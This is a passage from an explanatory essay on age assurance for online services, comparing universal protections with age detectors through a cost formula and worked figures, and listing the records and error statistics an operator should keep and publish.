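The main drawback of graded responses is that users may not notice them. An adult who gets an email about being moved to the teen version knows what to appeal, but one who gets slightly more guarded answers than other people may never find out. A service could tell users which protections are on and let verified adults switch them off.

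### Protections for everyone

Giving a protection to everyone, as in the earlier example of a crisis hotline number, can do less harm than relying on a detector. Let b be the share of users who are minors, m the share of minors the detector misses and a the share of adults it wrongly restricts. A universal protection costs (1 − b) × C_A per user. With the detector, the cost is b × m × C_M + (1 − b) × a × C_A. The universal version is better if

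C_A / C_M < (b × m) / ((1 − b) × (1 − a))

If 10% of users are minors, and the detector misses 12% of them and restricts 5% of adults, the right-hand side is about 1.4%. A protection should then cover everyone if failing to protect a minor is more than about 71 times as bad as imposing the protection on an adult. Showing a hotline number easily meets that standard, and many adults in distress would be glad to see it. A ban on romantic roleplay doesn't meet it if the earlier ratio of nine to one applies. If 30% of users are minors, the required ratio falls to about 18.

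A better detector weakens the case for universal protections. If it missed only 2% of minors in the 10% example, the required ratio would be more than 400.

Australia has moved slightly in this direction. In March 2026, the communications minister tied the definition of a restricted platform more closely to addictive or otherwise harmful design features. A platform that removed those features for everyone might fall outside the ban and not have to check ages under it. eSafety found that all ten platforms still met the new definition.

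Universal protections restrict every adult, a drawback that detectors partly avoid. If a service applied them to lawful sexual content or frank medical advice, adults would be left with only what it considers suitable for children, and they could not regain access by appealing. Universal protections work best when most adults would accept them for themselves, as with accounts that are private by default.

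### What an operator should record and publish

eSafety cautions against judging a platform's compliance by the number of accounts it has removed, and looks at its systems and processes instead. It also says that wrongly blocking people aged 16 or over doesn't appear to be widespread, but its evidence includes few systematic measurements, and people who lose an account may not complain to a regulator. An operator is in a better position to measure both errors, if it keeps the right records at each stage.

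| Stage | What to record | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Score, threshold and software version | Missed minors by year of age, and wrongly restricted adults |
| Unsure cases | Why the system didn't decide | Share of users it sent for further proof |
| Further check | Method, number of attempts and result | Errors by attempt, and share who gave up |
| Default | Which version the user had, and for how long | Typical time adults spent restricted |
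| Appeal or report | Outcome and waiting time | Share who appealed, and share who succeeded |
| Protection | Whether the rule worked | How often it failed for users known to be minors |

The operator should break down each published figure by sex, ethnicity and disability where there are enough cases. Sahoo and colleagues leave out a group's error rate when the model answered fewer than 25 of that group's cases, and they publish margins of error for the rest. The operator should also publish how often each group was sent for further proof, because outsiders could not tell from error rates alone whether it was using uncertainty as an excuse not to serve people it would rather avoid. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of such "strategic abstention" by institutions.

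The records can reveal faults in the procedure as well as in the software. Athar and colleagues suggest logging every gap between declared and estimated age, so that an unusually high rate at one enrolment centre or with one operator can prompt an audit. On a platform, a sudden rise in passes on the fourth or fifth attempt could mean that minors have learned how to beat the check.

The operator can't calculate the error rates from its logs alone, because it doesn't know the true ages of users who never face a check. For those users, it needs volunteers, as in the audits described earlier, or a random sample of accounts invited to verify. People who decline the invitation may differ from those who accept, so the operator should publish the response rate too.

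These logs could harm users because they record who failed an age check and on which site. The Indian system keeps its record of age discrepancies only for audits and doesn't use it as a lasting risk score against anyone. An online service could do the same, and delete individual entries once it has counted them.
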